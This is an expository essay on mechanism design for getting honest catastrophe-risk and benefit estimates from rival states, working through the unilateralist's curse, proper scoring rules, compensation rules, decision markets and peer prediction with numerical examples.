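# Getting honest risk and benefit estimates from rival powers

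## Why rival powers have reason to misstate risks

Some projects are dangerous, irreversible, and affect everyone no matter who carries them out. Candidates include spraying sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet and releasing an organism with an altered gene that spreads through wild populations. If several states could each carry out such a project, and have agreed to decide on it together, they need to know how likely it is to end in catastrophe and how much good it would do. The states' own laboratories and ministries hold much of that knowledge, so the estimates have to come from the states, each of which stands to gain or lose from the decision. Economists, statisticians and political scientists have studied how to get honest estimates from people with a stake in the outcome, mostly in more ordinary cases such as auctions and public works.

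A *power* is a state, bloc or other actor that can carry out the project alone and is subject to no higher authority. Its *belief* is the probability it actually assigns to catastrophe, and its *report* is the probability it states. Its *stake* is what it gains or loses from the collective decision, excluding any payment for its report. A power with a large stake may do best by reporting a probability far from its belief.

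### When the most optimistic estimate decides

Even if no power lies, a harmful project can go ahead when each power decides alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group of actors, any one of whom can launch a project. Each actor's estimate of the project's value equals the true value V* plus an independent random error, and the actor launches if the estimate is positive. If the project is harmful, so that V* is negative, and F is the cumulative distribution of the errors, a single actor holds back with probability F(−V*) and all N hold back with probability F(−V*)^N. The chance that at least one launches is 1 − F(−V*)^N. If the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1 and the project's true value is −1, this chance is 16% with one actor, 40% with three and 58% with five, and it approaches 100%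 as the number of actors grows.

In this model, the actor with the highest estimate decides the outcome, and that estimate is usually too high, even though nobody is reckless and no individual estimate leans towards optimism. Auction theorists call the same effect the winner's curse, in which the bidder who most overrates the prize is the one who pays for it. When any one actor can block a decision, the actor with the lowest estimate decides instead, and that estimate is usually too low. For example, one pessimistic signatory can stop a treaty that all must ratify, and a single pessimistic member with a veto can stop a UN Security Council resolution.

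An actor who understands its position can correct for it alone by asking what the project is worth given that everyone else has judged it not worth doing. In one case that Bostrom and colleagues work out, the actor would launch only if its estimate were above 0.54 when there are two actors, or above 1 when there are four. Actors who can talk to each other do better by pooling what they know and acting on the joint estimate. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) note in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, the working version of the paper, that the best joint estimate in the simple model is the average of the individual ones. A majority vote does nearly as well because it in effect follows the median estimate.

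All of this assumes, as Bostrom and colleagues state explicitly, that every actor wants only the common good and that actors disagree only about what serves it. Such actors have no reason to misstate the estimates they pool. In a footnote to the working version, Bostrom and colleagues observe that self-interested actors can make choices that are wrong for the group, either because their interest differs from the common good or because they overestimate their own gain.

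Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument for the curse but doubts that it is often a problem in practice. International negotiations are long and tedious, and they make governments share information and estimates of benefit along the way, so existing institutions already do much to counter the curse. He makes exceptions for rare disasters, under-regulated fields and new technologies. His example of a rare disaster is the escape or misuse of flu viruses that researchers had altered in the laboratory. When critics challenged that research, the researchers answered with internal reviews, reviews by colleagues with similar priorities, and general arguments for the pursuit of knowledge. Armstrong remarks that they were naturally defending their own interests. This seems to weaken his reassurance about negotiations, because the estimates governments share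 there also come from parties with a stake in the outcome.

### Three powers and an average

Suppose three powers, A, B and C, agree to a rule that would suit honest actors. They will average their reported estimates of the risk of catastrophe, and the project will proceed if the mean is below 5%.

| Power | Believed risk | Value of going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | +$200bn |
| B | 6% | −$50bn |
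| C | 8% | −$120bn |

The last column gives each power's stake after accounting for the danger as that power sees it. We assume that A would still want the project, and B and C would still oppose it, at every risk level discussed below.

Honest reports average 6%, so the project stops. To reverse this, A has to bring the sum of the three reports below 15%. B and C's reports add up to 14%, so a report just under 1% is enough. If A reports 0.9%, the mean is 4.97% and the project goes ahead. A gains $200bn by lowering its report about three points, and B and C lose $170bn between them.

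A power can also gain by exaggerating a risk. If the stakes stay the same but A, B and C believe the risk is 2%, 4% and 6%, the honest mean is 4% and the project proceeds. C can stop it by reporting 9%, which raises the mean to exactly 5% and saves C $120bn.

Those are the smallest lies that work, and A or C could find them only if it knew what the others would report. Without that knowledge, each does best to exaggerate as far as it can. A lower report from A never turns a go-ahead into a stop, so 0% is its safest choice, and by the same reasoning B and C should say 100%. But A can lower the mean by at most four-thirds of a point, while any power that reports 15% or more stops the project whatever the other two say. If all three exaggerate this way, the project stops under either set of beliefs, and nobody learns anything about the risk from the reports. Averaging was supposed to keep the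 most optimistic power from deciding for everyone, but among rivals it lets whichever power most dislikes the project veto it.

The powers have similar reason to misstate benefits. Suppose they drop the risk rule and instead add up what each says the project is worth to it, going ahead if the total is positive. The honest total is +$30bn, so the project proceeds (this rule and the risk rule disagree even when everyone is honest). C can stop it by claiming a loss of $150bn. A can restore it by claiming a gain of $250bn, C can then claim a larger loss, and because sums of money have no upper limit, the bidding can go on indefinitely.

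Whether a power overstates or understates its benefits and risks depends on what follows from the claim. Economists first met this problem in financing public goods such as clean air and national security, where people expect to pay according to the benefit they admit to. Paul Samuelson argued in 1954 that each person then has a selfish interest in giving "false signals" and feigning indifference (quoted in the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory*, 2007). If A had to compensate B and C in proportion to its stated gain, A would stop exaggerating that gain. It could state a gain of $171bn, still keep the total in its favor, and pay less.

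### What it would take for honesty to pay

A procedure is *incentive compatible* when an honest report serves each participant at least as well as any other, given some assumption about what the others do. Leonid Hurwicz introduced the idea in 1972, in a strict version that required honesty to be the best policy whatever the others report. Later work often requires only that honesty be best for each participant who expects the others to be honest. The average rule meets neither requirement, because when B and C honestly report 6% and 8%, A gets nothing by telling the truth and $200bn by lying.

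Rules that look fair can also fail to elicit honest reports. In his Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, Myerson (2007) gives the example of a single object for sale. The seller values it at $0 or $80 and the buyer at $20 or $100. Each value is equally likely, and each party knows only its own. A mediator hears both values and, if the buyer's is higher, recommends a sale at the price halfway between them. A seller who values the object at $0 and says so will sell for $10 or $50 with equal probability, for an average of $30. If he claims $80 instead, he loses the sale when the buyer's value is $20 but gets $90 when it is $100, for an average of $45, so he has reason to lie.

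Myerson then looks for the plan that treats both sides alike, removes the temptation to lie, and loses as few sales as possible. Under this plan, an eager party gets a better price when the other is reluctant, but one in six of those sales is called off at random. The eager seller now expects $33.33 whether he lies or not, so he has no reason to lie. However, one time in twelve, a worthwhile sale does not happen. The plan also requires secrecy. If the seller learned that the buyer had already admitted to being eager, claiming $80 would earn him $66.67 on average, compared with $50 for telling the truth, so he would lie again. The same problem arises when powers announce their estimates to one another in turn.

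Myerson found that plan by checking only honest procedures, which the *revelation principle* allowed him to do. A set of strategies is an equilibrium if no participant would gain by changing its own strategy while the others kept to theirs. Under this principle, any outcome that participants reach in equilibrium under any procedure, however much they lie, is also the outcome of some incentive-compatible procedure. The proof uses a trustworthy mediator, who hears everyone's private information in confidence, works out the lies they would have told under the original procedure, runs the procedure on those lies, and announces the result. Nobody gains by deceiving the mediator, because the mediator already lies on each participant's behalf as well as that participant could have done.

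In the case of the three powers, the mediator would convert A's honest 4% to 0%, convert the honest reports of B and C to 100%, and stop the project. The powers would report honestly, but the procedure would make no use of what they know. The principle therefore does not supply good procedures. It does imply that if no incentive-compatible procedure can make the decision follow the true risk, no questionnaire, voting scheme or bargaining protocol can do so either. The principle also does not guarantee that participants will report honestly, because the same procedure may have other equilibria in which they lie. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes a branch of theory that developed to address this problem.

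The most difficult condition for rival powers is commitment, meaning that the mediator must stick to the announced rule after hearing the truth. Suppose the three powers truthfully report beliefs of 2%, 4% and 6% to a mediator who has promised to stop the project whatever they report. The mediator now knows that the pooled estimate is 4%, which is under the agreed limit, and that A has a strong incentive to reopen the matter. If C suspects that the mediator will break the promise, C goes back to reporting 100%. Within a country, a court or a statute can enforce the rule, but rival powers have no comparable authority above them.

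Economists have worked out some of what remains possible when commitment fails. Bester and Strausz (2001), in *Contracting with Imperfect Commitment and the Revelation Principle*, studied a designer facing one informed party. The designer can still ask for the information directly and make the truth one of the party's best answers, but the party may not always tell the truth. This result does not hold with several parties. Evans and Reiche (2008), in *Imperfect commitment and the revelation principle*, showed that payments among the parties can restore it if only one of them has private information, so it does not cover three powers that each hold private beliefs. Krishna and Morgan (2008), in *Contracting For Information Under Imperfect Commitment*, studied a decision-maker who can commit to paying an adviser but not to acting on the advice in any particular way. The decision-maker could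 pay enough to get complete honesty, but the best contract never does this.

### How much a bare statement can carry

Without payments or committed rules, all that remains is *cheap talk*, meaning statements that carry no direct penalty for the speaker and that nobody can check. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that cheap talk can still convey some information between parties with different interests, and its model gives a way to measure how much.

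Suppose a sender knows how dangerous a project is, and a receiver decides how much precaution to take. The danger is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The receiver wants the level of precaution to equal the danger, while the sender wants it higher by a fixed amount b, the sender's bias. Each party's loss is the square of the difference between the level chosen and the level it wanted.

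Exact honesty cannot last here. If the receiver took the sender's number at face value, the sender would add b to it. A receiver who knew this would subtract b, and the sender would add more. Vaguer statements can survive, however. Crawford and Sobel proved that in every equilibrium the sender in effect reveals only which of a few intervals the danger lies in. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the original proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct one. The theorem stands.)

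The sizes of the intervals follow from one condition, which Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, of his course at MIT, sets out for this version of the model. At the boundary between two intervals, the sender must not care which of the two messages it sends. Say there are two messages, "low" and "high", split at t. On hearing "low" the receiver picks the middle of the lower interval, t/2. On hearing "high" it picks (1 + t)/2. A sender who sees a danger of exactly t wants t + b, and is indifferent when t + b lies halfway between those two choices:

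t + b = (2t + 1)/4, and so t = 1/2 − 2b.

With a bias of 0.1, the split falls at 0.3, and the receiver sets precaution at 0.15 or 0.65, depending on the message. The sender can't credibly communicate anything finer, because a third interval would need a bias below 1/12, or about 0.083. "Low" is the more precise of the two messages, so a sender who wants extra precaution is most informative when it concedes that the danger is slight. When the bias reaches 0.25, the split reaches 0, "low" no longer covers any cases, and the messages convey no information.

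The lost information hurts the sender as well as the receiver. At a bias of 0.1, the receiver's average loss is 1/12, or 0.083, with no communication and 0.031 with the two messages. The sender's average loss is always the receiver's plus b², so with the two messages the sender loses 0.041. It would lose only 0.010 if the receiver could trust it to tell the truth. Before it learns the facts, then, even a biased power would be better off if it could bind itself to tell the truth. This is probably the best reason to think that powers might accept a procedure that prevents them from lying.

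The three powers are in a worse position than the sender and receiver in Crawford and Sobel's model, though, because what that sender wants changes with the facts. A wants the project whether the risk is 2% or 8%, and Wolitzky lists a sender who always wants the same one of two decisions among the cases in which talk conveys nothing. If A itself stood to lose from the project once the risk reached, say, 20%, its approval would at least show that it believed the risk was lower. Having several senders can also help. If two of them know the same fact, the receiver can sometimes make honesty an equilibrium by threatening to respond to conflicting reports with a decision that both dislike. But A, B and C already disagree honestly, so a mismatch between their reports doesn't prove that anyone lied.

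### Five answers

Statisticians who study forecasting would pay each power for accuracy, using a *proper scoring rule*, a payment based on the report and the outcome whose expected value is highest when the report matches the power's belief. Economists and computer scientists who work on *peer prediction* would score each report by how well it predicts the other participants' reports, so they need not wait for an outcome. Mechanism designers who follow Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves would change the decision rule so that a participant whose report changes the decision pays for the loss this causes everyone else. Game theorists and scholars of international cooperation look for agreements that each power would rather keep than break, without anyone to enforce them. James Fearon argues that states' incentives to misrepresent what they know help explain war, and political scientists who follow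 him trust acts that a bluffing state would not take more than they trust stated numbers. Economists who follow Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom study evidence that a party can withhold but cannot forge. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts this approach with Crawford and Sobel's.

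## Paying each power for the accuracy of its estimate

In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier suggested grading weather forecasts by comparing the stated probabilities with the weather that followed. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, traces scoring rules back to his suggestion. In principle, a payer could score rival powers' estimates in the same way and pay each power according to its score. The payer would not have to see a power's evidence, understand its models or guess its motives, because the payment would depend only on the report and on what later happens. If a power cares only about the payment, it does best by reporting honestly, whatever the other powers report, so the method meets Hurwicz's strict version of incentive compatibility.

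### Why an honest report earns the most

Let r be the reported probability of catastrophe, and let x equal 1 if the catastrophe happens and 0 if it does not. Under the *quadratic rule*, which statisticians also call the Brier rule, the power receives

k(1 − (x − r)²),

where k is the scale of the score, a sum of money. With k at $1bn, a power that reports 4% receives $998m if nothing goes wrong and $78m if the catastrophe happens.

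Suppose the power's belief is p. It then expects a squared error of

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p − 2pr + r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p),

and so an average payment of k[1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²]. The report appears only in the last term, which is zero when r equals p and lowers the payment otherwise. Honesty therefore earns the most, and misreporting by an amount d, in either direction, costs exactly k·d².

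Squaring the error keeps the penalty for small errors low, so a report that is one percentage point off costs a power only a ten-thousandth of k. This helps honest powers, whose beliefs are never very precise. Heckerman (2023), in *Heckerthoughts*, doubts that people can usually tell a belief of 0.601 from one of 0.599. But a power that would gain from misreporting can also shift its report by a point and lose just as little.

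Under the *logarithmic rule*, the power receives a constant plus k times the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever happened. Honest reporting again maximizes its expected payment, and lies about rare events cost it more than under the quadratic rule. If A believes 4% and reports 0.9%, its expected payment falls by 0.00096k under the quadratic rule and by 0.029k under the logarithmic one, about thirty times as much. But if the catastrophe follows that report, the logarithmic rule deducts 4.7k, whereas the quadratic rule never deducts more than k. If A had reported 0%, it would owe an infinite sum.

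Leonard Savage in 1971, and Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery in 2007, described all proper scoring rules at once. In the form that Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, give the theorem, a rule is proper exactly when the payment for reporting the probabilities r, if outcome o occurs, equals

G(r) − G′(r)·r + G′ₒ(r)

for some convex function G, meaning one whose graph never bends downward. Here G′ is the slope of G, with one component for each outcome. (The theorem sets aside rules with infinite penalties, except for an outcome to which the reporter gave no chance.)

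The formula can be drawn as a graph, with the power's belief p on the horizontal axis, from 0 to 1. The height of the curve G is what an honest power with that belief expects to earn. For the quadratic rule, G(p) = k(1 − p + p²), which sags in the middle. Each report fixes two payments, one if all goes well and one after a catastrophe. If the first is plotted at the left edge and the second at the right edge, the straight line between them shows what a power with any given belief would expect to earn from that report. Under a proper rule, each line touches the curve at the reported belief and never rises above it. If a power lies, the line for its report is on or below the curve at its real belief, and the gap is how much the power expects to lose by lying. If the curve has no straight stretches, every lie lowers the power's expected earnings, and the rule is *strictly* proper.

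The sag also gives powers a reason to gather information. Suppose a power believes the risk is 4%, and a study would move that belief to 0% or 8% with equal probability. The study would raise the power's expected payment by 0.0016k. If k is $1bn, a study costing less than $1.6m would pay for itself.

Proper rules can also arise without anyone designing a payment. Suppose an adviser bears the loss from someone else's decision, and the decision-maker always takes the best action for the adviser's forecast. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) shows that the adviser then faces a proper scoring rule, because a false forecast can't lead to an action the adviser expects to turn out better than the one an honest forecast would produce. So a power whose interests matched the group's would not need to be paid for honesty. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) adds the converse, that every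 proper rule is the payoff from some decision problem of this kind, and credits the equivalence to earlier work, including Savage's.

### Charging a power for what the decision brings it

A's interests do not match the group's. If k is $1bn, A loses $961,000 in expected score by lowering its report from 4% to 0.9%, but it gains a project worth $200bn. The score alone would deter that lie only if k exceeded $208tn.

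*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) studies this conflict using the example of a small-town mayor planning a ceremony. The mayor will hold it in the park if the chance of rain is below some threshold, and will otherwise rent a banquet hall. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gets a small kickback if the mayor rents it. In the model, the mayor commits to a policy that assigns a decision to every possible forecast, and knows what the forecaster gains from each combination of decision and weather.

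The forecaster gets the whole kickback once the report crosses the threshold. If the forecaster's belief lies just on the wrong side, a tiny lie can secure it, and the quadratic rule's penalty for so small a lie is close to zero. Raising the scale of the rule's payments narrows the range of beliefs at which lying is profitable but never eliminates it.

Boutilier's solution is a *compensation rule*. The mayor pays an ordinary proper score and deducts whatever the forecaster gains from the decision that the forecast brings about:

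payment = proper score − gain from the decision.

The forecaster's total is the payment plus the gain. Because the payment already deducts the gain, the total is just the proper score, so honesty is best again. Boutilier also proves the converse, that any payment that makes honesty best for this forecaster must equal a proper score minus the gain.

The forecaster does not need to know the mayor's threshold. The mayor only has to publish the score, promise to deduct the value of whatever decision follows, and let the forecaster check that decision afterwards. This matters for the three powers because A does not know what B and C will report, so it cannot tell in advance which decision its own report will produce.

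The rule charges A $200bn whenever the project proceeds. A then has nothing to gain from either decision, so a small score is enough to make honesty its best option. With k at $1bn, reporting 0.9% instead of 4% still costs A $961,000 and no longer gains it anything. B and C would lose from the project, so if it proceeds the rule instead pays B $50bn and C $120bn. To set these amounts, the payer must know each power's stakes, and any error in estimating them restores some incentive to lie.

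The payments must also make a power willing to take part, and Boutilier gives two conditions for this. *Weak participation* requires that an honest reporter never expect a negative payment, which means the curve G must be at least as high as the reporter's gain from the decision its honest report produces. *Strong participation* requires G to be at least as high as the reporter's gain from its *favorite* decision, so that it can't do better by staying away and hoping for that decision. The bare charge fails both conditions for A. Adding $200bn to A's payment in every case satisfies both without changing A's incentives, because the amount doesn't depend on A's report. The table gives the payments before the small score.

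| Power | Bare deduction, project proceeds | With strong participation, project proceeds | With strong participation, project stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | pays $200bn | nothing | receives $200bn |
| B | receives $50bn | receives $50bn | nothing |
| C | receives $120bn | receives $120bn | nothing |
| Balance | $30bn left over | $170bn to find | $200bn to find |

Boutilier proves that no cheaper rule satisfies strong participation. A can insist on that condition because a power that can launch alone gets its favorite decision by refusing to take part. B and C can't insist on it, because A may launch even if they refuse, so they might accept less.

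Someone still has to provide the money. With beliefs of 4%, 6% and 8%, the project stops and A is owed $200bn. B and C together gain only $170bn from stopping it, so they would rather let it proceed than pay A. Rival powers are also none of the three kinds of expert that Boutilier advises decision-makers to consult: those who share the decision-maker's interests, those whose interests are small compared with the decision-maker's, and those whom the decision-maker can compel to forecast, as a manager can compel an employee.

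A single charge of $200bn is also too simple if A's gain depends on how the project turns out. Suppose A would gain $300bn if the project is safe and lose $2,200bn if it ends in catastrophe. If A believes the risk of catastrophe is 4%, the project is worth $200bn to it on average. If A instead believed the risk was 2%, the project would be worth $250bn, and A would still expect to gain $50bn from approval after paying a flat $200bn charge. Boutilier's formula deducts the gain separately for each outcome, so A would be charged $300bn after a safe launch and *paid* $2,200bn after a catastrophe. The payer would be insuring A against the catastrophe, and A might not survive to collect.

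### When the outcome appears only if the project proceeds

The powers find out whether the project is catastrophic only if they allow it, so if they stop it, they have no outcome against which to score anyone's estimate. Boutilier's mayor, by contrast, finds out whether it rained no matter where the ceremony takes place.

Cancelling the score when the project stops gives even a disinterested power a stake in whether it proceeds. Suppose such a power is the only one reporting, and the project proceeds only if its report is below 5%. It believes the risk is 6%. If it says so, the project stops and it earns nothing. If it reports 4.9%, the project proceeds and it expects to earn about 0.94k. Removing the fixed part of the payment, so that the power only loses money for errors, reverses the incentive. A power that believes the risk is 4% will then report 5% or more, to stop the project and avoid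 being scored.

When several options are uncertain, the distortion can favor the worse one. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company that will invest in solar or wind energy, whichever looks more likely to be profitable. The current forecast gives solar a 2/3 chance of profit and wind a 2/5 chance. An expert, who will be the last to report, agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. The company pays for improvements to the forecast, but scores only the option it chooses. If the expert corrects only the solar forecast, the company picks wind, where the expert has improved nothing, and the expert earns nothing. If the expert also claims that wind has no chance, the company picks solar, and the expert expects to earn 2/9 of a unit for the solar correction. The expert therefore gains by steering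 the company away from the better investment. The powers could face the same problem when choosing between two designs for a project, or when stopping a project has uncertain dangers of its own, as leaving a warming planet uncooled would.

Chen and Kash report that Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that no score can be strictly proper when the reports fully determine the decision, because an expert loses no money by misreporting on options that nobody will take. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) notes that a symmetric score, which treats all outcomes alike and rewards only accuracy, cannot ensure honesty even about the option taken. A decision-maker who uses such a score cannot both identify the best option and be sure of taking it.

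Chen and Kash's remedy is to give every option some chance of being chosen and to divide the score by that chance. Suppose the powers launch with 99% probability if the mean report is below 5%, and with 1% probability otherwise. If they launch when the mean report is 5% or higher, they multiply each power's score by 100. A score that is 100 times larger but arrives 1% of the time is worth the same on average as an ordinary score that arrives every time. A power's report can still change the chance of a launch, but changing that chance no longer changes the power's average earnings. Chen and colleagues show that strict honesty about every option requires this kind of randomizing, with every option always possible.

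A company testing advertisements can accept occasional random decisions, but powers deciding on an irreversible project cannot. If every power honestly reported a 50% risk, they would still launch one time in a hundred, accepting a one-in-200 chance of catastrophe just to keep the estimates honest. They could cut the chance of an unwanted launch to one in a million, but then a score with a $1bn scale would have to grow to $1,000tn if the launch happened. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) lists highly variable rewards and large worst-case losses among the drawbacks of randomizing. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes insurance that moves the financial risk to a third party, but no insurer can take over the physical risk of the launch.

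The lottery also has a commitment problem. The powers would all want to cancel a launch that they all thought too dangerous, and if they expected to cancel it, the incentive to report honestly would disappear.

### Forecasting a test, or buying a share

Wang and Pfeiffer let the decision-maker choose without a lottery by scoring forecasts of something other than the project's outcome. In their basic version, she privately holds a signal, which is evidence statistically related to how well an option would turn out. The experts forecast the signal one after another, and she scores each forecast against it. Because no expert's score depends on her choice, she can then pick the option that looks best given the forecasts and her own signal.

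If she has no signal of her own, she can pay one adviser a share of her profit for a signal and score everyone else against it. Or she can get signals from two experts by peer prediction, rewarding them when their answers agree and using their record on similar earlier tasks to penalize blind agreement. Both methods fail if those who supply the signals collude with those who forecast them.

For the powers, the signal could come from a contained trial, such as releasing an altered insect into a sealed enclosure, that they run whatever they later decide. Each power would forecast the result and receive a score once it was known. The forecasts would still influence the final decision, so A would still need the $200bn charge. The larger difficulty is translating a trial result into a risk of catastrophe. Wang and Pfeiffer note that the decision-maker can work out the best use of the forecasts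 if she knows how the signals relate to the outcomes, and can otherwise learn it from experience. In their simulations, signals indicated the correct outcome two-thirds of the time, and the agents learned over repeated rounds to do about as well as a statistical model with access to everyone's information. But an irreversible project allows no repeated rounds, and its worst effects may appear only at full scale.

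In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study what a decision-maker can learn from an expert if she always follows the expert's recommendation and pays according to the outcome. Paying for accuracy alone leads experts to recommend whatever is easiest to predict, so an option that is certain to turn out badly scores higher than a good option with many possible outcomes. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that the only payment schemes that avoid this problem are those that give or sell the expert shares in the decision-maker's success.

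A sale of this kind would suit a decision on whether to launch. Suppose a single power can buy claims that each pay $1 if the project proceeds without catastrophe. The price starts at 95 cents and rises by one cent for every billion claims sold, and the project proceeds if the power buys any. A power that believes the risk is 4% values a claim at 96 cents, so it buys a billion at an average price of 95.5 cents. The purchase reveals its belief, and it expects a profit of $5m. A power that believes the risk is 6% values a claim at 94 cents and buys none. If it bought a billion anyway to appear more confident, it would expect to lose $15m. If the project does not proceed, there are no claims to settle, so nobody needs to know how it would have turned out.

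The power that buys nothing in the sale reveals only that it puts the risk at 5% or more, so nobody learns whether it believes 6% or 60%. More generally, Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that these schemes can give experts a strict incentive to reveal only the expected value of the recommended option, not other details such as how widely its outcomes vary. This matters little when only two outcomes are possible, because the expected value then determines the risk. They also find that the schemes must not let experts sell claims short, because an expert who profits from failure has a reason to recommend a project that will fail.

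Another drawback is that, with several experts, the payments cannot in general depend on how far each expert's report moves the group's estimate, so an expert who contributes nothing new may still earn money. These results all assume that the experts have no outside interests. But A has a $200bn stake, beside which its expected profit of $5m from the sale would be negligible, so the sale works only if the compensation rule is also in place.

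Randomizing, compensation rules, proxies and zero-sum joint scores do not seem interchangeable for rival powers, although *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) lists them as interchangeable ways to obtain an outcome that the advice cannot influence. The compensation rule removes a power's stake, but Boutilier's version assumes that the outcome will be visible whatever the decision. A contained trial or a sale of claims deals with outcomes that would not otherwise be visible but leaves the stake in place, so the powers would need one of these together with the compensation rule.

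### Markets whose traders have a stake

Prediction markets apply scoring rules to many forecasters at once. In Robin Hanson's version, a public forecast starts at some value and any trader may change it. Once the outcome is known, each trader receives the score of the new forecast minus the score of the one it replaced. With k at $1bn, a trader who believes the risk is 4% and moves the forecast from 6% to 4% expects to earn $400,000. The scores of the intermediate forecasts cancel, so the sponsor pays only the difference between the last forecast's score and the first's.

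Suppose the project will launch if the forecast is below 5%, and a trader who believes the risk is 6% would gain $200bn from the launch. Moving the forecast from 6% to 4.9% costs that trader an expected $121,000. A disinterested trader who also believed the risk was 6% could expect to earn the same $121,000 by moving it back. But if A, B and C are the only traders, those who might correct a false forecast have large stakes of their own, and whoever trades last decides whether the project launches.

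Traders can have reasons to mislead even when they have no stake in the decision. Chen and colleagues point out that someone who can trade more than once may post a false forecast, wait for others to follow it, and then profit from correcting them. Chen and Kash cite work on two related problems. Dimitrov and Sami examined traders who misreport in one market in order to profit in another. Shi, Conitzer and Guo examined traders who can bring about the event they are forecasting, as terrorists could in a market on terrorist attacks. They derived scores that remove the incentive to do so. The power that carries out the project could also affect the outcome it forecasts, since its precautions partly determine the risk.

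Boutilier tried to build the compensation rule into a market and found that it did not fit easily. In an ordinary market, each trader in effect pays off the one before. If the new trader pays only the previous trader's compensation, a trader who expects someone else to overturn the decision will report dishonestly to gain compensation. If the new trader instead pays the previous trader's total, including the stake, those who trade will report honestly. But some will prefer not to trade, because they already like the decision implied by the current forecast and would gain less by replacing it.

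A sponsor can keep such traders in the market by paying a subsidy. Boutilier sees no way to stop that subsidy from growing in proportion to the number of traders, even when they all want the same thing. The subsidy can be smaller if the traders who gain most from each decision trade first. The three powers meet this condition if A trades first, then B, then C. Even so, A's honest estimate of 4% would imply a launch, B's estimate of 6% would then cancel it, and at that point the sponsor would owe A $200bn.

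## Scoring each power's estimate against the others'

If the powers stop the project, there will be no outcome to score their estimates against, and if they go ahead, the harm may take decades to appear. Peer prediction can work without an outcome because each power's scientists have studied the same project, so one power's findings help predict what the others have found.

### Checking one report against another

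Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed the method in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2004; published in *Management Science* in 2005) for uses such as product ratings, grant panels and academic refereeing. Each participant sees a private signal and reports it to the payer. The payer uses the report to calculate how likely a second participant is to have seen each possible signal, and treats those probabilities as the first participant's forecast. The payer then applies a proper scoring rule to compare the forecast with the second participant's report.

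Suppose everyone agrees that the *prior* chance of danger, meaning the chance before anyone looks at evidence, is 0.3. Each power runs one study, which comes out "high" with probability 0.8 if the project is dangerous and 0.2 if it is not, and the studies err independently. Any one study then comes out "high" with probability 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38. If A's study comes out "high", the chance of danger rises to 0.24/0.38 = 0.632, and the chance that B's study also came out "high" is

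0.632 × 0.8 + 0.368 × 0.2 = 0.579.

If A's study comes out "low", the chance of danger falls to 0.06/0.62 = 0.097, and the chance of a "high" from B falls to 0.258.

When A says "high", it in effect forecasts 0.579, and when it says "low", it forecasts 0.258. Under the quadratic rule, a lie in either direction adds (0.579 − 0.258)² = 0.103 to the expected squared error, which costs A $103m on average if k is $1bn. A can leave this arithmetic to the payer, as long as it trusts the payer to do it correctly. But A must also expect B to be honest, so peer prediction meets only the weaker version of incentive compatibility.

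Miller and colleagues warn against paying powers for giving the same answer, because someone with an unusual experience still expects others to have had the usual one. Suppose the prior chance of danger is 0.1 instead of 0.3. If A's study comes out "high", A still thinks there is a 62% chance that B's came out "low", so a payment for matching would lead A to suppress its warning. Under peer prediction, reporting "high" commits A only to a forecast of 0.385 that B's study also came out "high", which is exactly what A believes.

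The method also gives each power a reason to do research. In the first example, a power that skips the study does best by always saying "low", which gives an expected squared error of 0.250. Running the study and reporting honestly lowers that to 0.211. With k at $1bn, the study is worth running if it costs less than about $39m.

These incentives weaken quickly when the danger is rare. A lie adds 0.028 to the expected error at a prior of 10%, but less than 0.0005 at a prior of 1%. At 1%, about 96% of "high" results are false alarms, and one power's false alarm doesn't help predict another's. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes the limiting case, in which a participant's signal is unrelated to the report used to score that participant, and giving the same answer every time does at least as well as honesty. To make lying as costly at a prior of 1% as it is at 30%, the payer would have to multiply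 k by more than 200.

Miller and colleagues also suggest raising k to overcome conflicts of interest. If A's report decided the matter, though, k would have to exceed $1.9tn to overcome A's $200bn stake, even at a prior of 0.3. The payer could use the compensation rule instead, but would have the same problem financing it. Most of this literature does not address the difficulty. Ghosh, Ligett and colleagues (2018) point out in *Buying Private Data without Verification* that it had dealt with participants who care only about what they are paid, not about how their reports are used.

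### When everyone agrees to say "low"

If A and B ignore their studies and always say "low", each is forecasting a 0.258 chance that the other says "high", though the other never does.

| What both powers do | Average squared error for each |
|---|---|
| Report honestly | 0.211 |
| Always say "high" | 0.177 |
| Always say "low" | 0.067 |

Both powers always saying "low" is an equilibrium, because if A alone switched to "high", its error would rise to 0.335. Each power also earns more this way than by being honest ($145m more if k is $1bn), but the payer learns nothing. Game theorists call this kind of equilibrium *uninformative*. If both powers also want the project to go ahead, they have a second reason to agree on "low".

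*Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) works out every equilibrium of the method for questions with two possible signals. It shows that a payer who knows the prior can make the honest equilibrium pay more than any other by choosing the scoring rule and slightly modifying the method.

In one such change, the payer fines each of three powers half of k whenever the other two give the same answer. A power cannot affect its own fine, so the fine doesn't change its incentive to be honest. If all three always say "low", they always pay the fine, and each loses 0.567k in total. If they are all honest, the other two agree 68% of the time, and each loses 0.551k. Honesty now pays slightly better, but the payer had to know the prior and the reliability of the studies to set the fine.

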